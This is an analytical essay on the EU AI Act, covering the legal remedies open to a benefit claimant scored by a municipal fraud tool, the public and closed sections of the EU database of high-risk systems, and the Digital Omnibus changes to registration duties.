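If the Act's high-risk duties already apply to the city's tool, the claimant could begin by asking for an explanation under Article 86. The city might tell her that the tool gave her a high score because her income was irregular, and that the caseworker relied on that score. She would then know what to dispute. But Article 86 does not require the city to reconsider its decision, and an explanation of her own case would not show whether the tool wrongly flags disabled people more often than others.

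She could then complain to the market surveillance authority, for example that the caseworker had no training in overseeing the tool. If the authority investigates, it can order changes to the tool or remove it from use, but the Act gives it no power to award her the benefit. If it ignores her complaint, she will have to seek a remedy under national administrative law, where a court may decide that she has no standing because the complaint gave her no right to a decision.

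Data protection law gives her more remedies. The data protection authority must handle her complaint and tell her the outcome, and she can take both the authority and the city to court. She can also have wrong data corrected, and can claim compensation if a breach of the GDPR caused her damage, including distress.

Article 22, one of the GDPR's strongest protections, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so the city will point to its caseworker's role. That defence has been weaker since 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it. She would therefore have a decent argument if caseworkers nearly always follow the tool, but Article 22 would probably not apply if her caseworker really weighed the evidence.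 National law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards.

In equality law, the difficulty is proof. A claimant must first show facts that suggest discrimination, and the burden then shifts to the defendant to show that there was none. To establish those facts, she would normally need to know how the tool treats other people, but *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act* (2025) finds that access to such evidence remains conditional and often subject to strict procedural requirements. The city's FRIA could help if she can obtain it. An equality body could help more, because Article 77 lets it ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system when the documents are not enough.

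EU equality law also has a large gap in this kind of case, because its directives prohibit race discrimination in social security but cover disability only in employment. A disabled claimant refused housing benefit therefore depends mainly on national equality law, which varies by country.

The administrative appeal is the only route that directly challenges the refusal. A court or tribunal can annul the refusal, and in some countries can grant the benefit itself. The court or tribunal may never need to examine the tool, because she could win by proving that her income was low enough. This is the best route for her, but it is a poor way to protect others because the tool will keep scoring them in the same way. Appeal deadlines are often short, and she might miss hers while waiting for an explanation.

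### Does existing law already do the job?

The legislators thought existing remedies were largely sufficient. Recital 170, printed with Article 85 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies to people whose rights AI systems adversely affect. On this view, separate remedies in the AI Act would duplicate the GDPR and risk conflicting rulings. They would also require product inspectors to judge individual complaints, which they lack the staff and experience to do.

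There is good evidence for part of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* reviews cases to show that courts and regulators apply the GDPR to automated decisions well beyond Article 22, including through its rules on transparency and fairness. Older human rights law has also worked without the AI Act. In 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from many agencies to flag possible benefit fraud, because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. But a coalition of organisations spent about two years on that case, and a person who cannot pay the rent would struggle to do the same.

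CDT Europe later concluded that the legislators' assumption was misguided. Its staff members Lazaro Cabrera and Maier reported this research in March 2026, about two years after McGowan left, so it is not her work. They say the GDPR gives people real rights of action, but that it can be hard to tell which of the many companies that help build an AI system is responsible. They find the shifted burden of proof in equality law valuable, but think opaque algorithms limit how much it can help. They also describe collective actions as expensive and hard to fund.

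Their article gives legal reasoning but no figures on how many claimants try these routes or how many are unsuccessful, so it cannot show how often existing law fails them. It is most persuasive on compensation, because legislators were relying on a separate law to cover it and that law was never adopted.

That law was the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, even to people who had not yet sued. In some circumstances courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the directive would have covered harms such as discrimination and invasions of privacy, but not harm to groups or society. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

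The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it offers the benefit claimant a poor substitute. It compensates for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for discrimination alone or for lost benefit payments. CDT's *AILD withdrawal Joint Open Letter* (2025), a coalition text that also postdates McGowan's directorship, objects that the directive allows no claim against a deployer such as a bank or public institution. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, but Lazaro Cabrera and Maier note that this happens only once proceedings have begun, so people must decide whether to sue before they see that evidence.

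The withdrawn directive would not have solved the claimant's problem either. She would usually still have had to prove fault. The open letter argues that a welfare claimant cannot feasibly show that a risk-scoring system led to an unjustified loss of benefits, and its signatories wanted liability without fault. That would help her considerably, but it would also make a city pay for errors it could not reasonably have prevented, and some cities would respond by giving up useful tools along with bad ones.

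A narrower change would avoid most of these objections. Lawmakers could require market surveillance authorities to answer complaints within a fixed time and let complainants go to court if they don't, as Parliament proposed in 2023. The authorities would need more staff, but they would not have to decide who deserves a benefit. Existing law is weakest on this point, because the GDPR's right to an answer covers only complaints about personal data, and no other body is responsible for enforcing most of the AI Act.

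## Public information about high-risk systems

The benefit claimant can ask for an explanation or complain only if she knows that the city used a scoring tool. She could learn this in different ways, each suited to a different kind of reader.

A market surveillance authority can demand the provider's technical documents and order changes to the tool, but it must keep much of what it reads confidential and might not investigate until someone raises a problem. A notice to a disabled claimant lets her use her own rights, but it doesn't tell her whether the tool treats other disabled people the same way. Anyone can search a public register, even before the tool has harmed anybody. A journalist could use it to compare cities, and a disability group could find out which cities to question.

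A register is much less useful if it lists only products. If it showed that a company was selling software in the Netherlands to detect benefit fraud, a reader could not tell which of the country's more than 300 municipalities had bought it, or whether any had.

### From products to uses

Under Article 60 of the Commission's 2021 draft, the Commission would run a public database of Annex III systems. The weakness was that only providers, not users, would enter information, namely their products and the purpose of each.

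Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) calls the database one of the draft's most valuable provisions, but says it should also list every use. Knowing that software for assigning school places is on the EU market is of little use to a student who needs to know whether her own school uses it.

Access Now also wanted public authorities to publish their impact assessments in full, because people cannot switch to another provider when a public service uses AI. Its proposal would have let companies redact theirs, but anyone could have obtained the full version on request. That would have made the redactions almost pointless, and companies would probably have responded by writing as little as possible.

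McGowan's office, CDT Europe, called for mandatory transparency that year, but its *Response to the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* did not ask for a register. It did complain that governments often introduce benefit algorithms without much public debate, a problem that a register of uses would help with.

The office itself proposed a legal framework that would give academics and civil society access to research data while protecting privacy. In one respect this was more ambitious than a register, because researchers could use the data to check whether a fraud tool wrongly flags disabled people, rather than only learn that the tool exists. The AI Act does not give outside researchers this right of access.

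By 2023 Parliament and the Council both accepted that public bodies should register their use of high-risk systems. Parliament wanted the largest online platforms to register their use too, but the negotiators dropped that requirement.

### What the final rules require

Under Article 49, a provider must register itself and its Annex III system before putting the system on the market. A public body that uses the system must then register itself, select the system in the database and record its use. Article 26(8) helps enforce this by barring public bodies from using a system they find missing from the database. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

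Private deployers may register voluntarily, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, but few companies have much reason to do so. The recital also says that the public part of the database should be free, machine-readable and searchable by keyword.

Annex VIII lists what each party must enter. For the city's fraud tool, the provider would give the tool's purpose, a basic description of its inputs and operating logic, the countries where it is available and the instructions for use. The city would add its name, a link to the provider's entry and summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment and any data protection impact assessment. Neither the provider nor the city has to say how many people the tool scores or how often it is wrong.

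This improves on the 2021 draft. But the city summarises its own assessment, and the Act does not require anyone to check the summary against the original. A city whose trial showed bias against disabled claimants might write only that "some differences in error rates" remained subject to human review. Banks and insurers that must write a FRIA do not have to register, so the public will not see even a summary of theirs.

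The duty to notify people covers more deployers than the duty to register. Under Article 26(11), any deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. A supermarket that screens CVs with such a system must therefore tell applicants. The notice may be their only source of information, because the register will list the software but not the supermarket's use of it.

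The article does not say when or how deployers must give the notice. A recital says the notice should cover the system's purpose and the type of decisions involved, and mention the right to an explanation. A deployer might argue that a line in a long privacy policy is enough, although hardly any applicants would read it.

### The closed section

In December 2022 the Council proposed to exempt AI systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control from registration. Ceraulo and Reis reported this in the June 2023 bulletin and, on behalf of McGowan's office, urged the negotiators to reject the exemption. They wanted police and migration authorities to be fully transparent about their use of AI.

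The negotiators agreed that these systems would be registered in a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read (Article 49(4)). In their 2024 table of providers' duties, Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan refer only to "a public EU database", which is right for most Annex III systems but not for these.

The closed entries also contain less information than the public ones. The table includes the 2026 changes to the entries for systems that providers judged not to be high-risk.

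| | Most Annex III systems | Policing, migration, asylum and borders | Judged not high-risk by the provider, outside those areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the entry | Everyone | The Commission and certain national authorities | Everyone |
| Provider, product and purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs and operating logic | Yes | No | No |
| Countries where it is available | Yes | Yes | No, removed in 2026 |
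| Public bodies using it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summary of the FRIA | Yes, from public bodies | No | No |

### A risk score at the border

Suppose a border authority uses software to estimate how likely visitors are to overstay. A woman arrives to see her sister, the software gives her a high score, and an officer questions her and refuses her entry.

The authority should tell her that it used a high-risk system, and she can then ask what part the score played. EU border law separately entitles her to written reasons and an appeal, but the standard refusal form has no box for a risk score. If the authority uses the system for law enforcement, such as finding smugglers, the Act refers instead to the EU's data protection rules for police, which let member states delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. In either case she cannot look the system up.

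A journalist who searches the database will find neither the product nor the authority's use of it. She could check procurement notices or file a freedom of information request, but only if she already suspects that the system exists.

The regulator can find out far more than the public can. For border systems, the regulator must be a data protection authority or a body with similar independence. It can see who supplies the software and which authority uses it, and it should receive the results of the fundamental rights impact assessment directly. It can also demand the technical documents and, under stricter conditions, the source code. If the border authority built the system, the documents stay on that authority's premises and only the regulator's staff with security clearance may read them.

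Equality bodies are in a weaker position because, unless they are also the designated regulator, they cannot browse the closed section to learn which documents to request. A system used exclusively for national security will not appear there, because it falls outside the Act.

### The case for secrecy

Ceraulo and Reis, who opposed the Council's position, report that the Council sought several exemptions to protect "sensitive operational data" about law enforcement. A serious argument for these exemptions is that a smuggling network that knows which software a border authority uses can study the supplier's marketing, look for former employees or buy a similar product to test. It can then coach people to avoid a high score.

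Entries that look harmless on their own could be dangerous together. A searchable EU-wide register would show which borders had automated screening, and smugglers could move their routes to avoid them. Authorities could not easily undo the damage, since replacing a border system can take years. An independent regulator can still supervise systems listed in a closed section, and can examine them in more depth than a member of the public could.

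People at the border arguably need outside scrutiny of the systems used on them more than most. They cannot refuse the screening, many cannot vote in the country that runs it, and someone sent home the same day will struggle to find a lawyer. Secrecy makes the screening even harder to challenge, as it does with the police AI that CDT Europe criticised in 2021.

Outside scrutiny has worked in this area before. In 2020 the British Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applicants by risk, partly on the basis of nationality, after the campaign groups JCWI and Foxglove challenged it in court. The tool had been in use for about five years by then. A public register might have led to an earlier challenge, although the case does not prove that one is essential, since the groups succeeded without it.

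The secrecy argument is convincing for scoring criteria, thresholds and the locations of checks. It is much weaker for the fact that a national border authority uses software to assess visitors, which smugglers will probably assume anyway. It is weaker still for an office tool that helps staff examine residence applications, yet Article 49(4) treats both alike. The legislators could have made publication the rule and let authorities withhold particular details if the regulator agreed.

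The closed entries also leave out the FRIA summary and the system's operating logic, which secrecy from the public does not explain. Storing less in one database does limit the damage from a hack, and the regulator can get the information elsewhere. But a regulator deciding which of fifty systems to inspect first would find those two items the most useful.

### Systems that providers judge not high-risk

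The Commission wanted the Digital Omnibus to remove the registration requirement for providers that use the Article 6 exemption. It argued that systems posing no significant risk should not require the same paperwork as systems that do.

The objection is that outsiders learn through registration that a provider has exempted its own system. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) expected civil society to search the database for systems that providers had wrongly exempted.

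Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council kept the duty but shortened the entry. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* deletes points 7 and 9 from the relevant part of Annex VIII. Point 7 was a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and point 9 was the list of countries where it is available.

For example, the provider of software that extracts information from CVs without ranking the candidates must still state which exemption applies, such as the one for systems that only perform a preparatory task. It no longer has to give its reasons publicly or say where it sells the product. Deployers do not register exempted systems, so the database will not link the software to any country or employer. If an exempted system is for border control, even the non-public entry omits the exemption the provider relied on.

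In March 2026, after McGowan had left CDT Europe, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier warned that the drafts under negotiation would let providers omit key information from these entries. The final text largely confirms their concern. Omitting a summary of the assessment appears to save providers little work, since they must write the assessment anyway and could summarise it in a few sentences. Journalists, unlike the authorities, have no right under the Act to request the full assessment.

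### Is the database running?

The database does not appear to be running as of December 2026. An article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* reported in the summer that registration had apparently been delayed until the second half of 2027, and there has been no sign of an earlier launch since.

The article also noted that the Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules but not Article 49, so the duty to register formally began on 2 August 2026. In practice, the duty probably doesn't apply to any systems yet, because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not cover Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The ban on public bodies using unregistered systems starts on the same day.

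Even then, the register will have gaps, because public authorities have longer to make their older systems comply with the Act. For example, a city that already uses AI to score benefit claims may not appear in the register until 2030.
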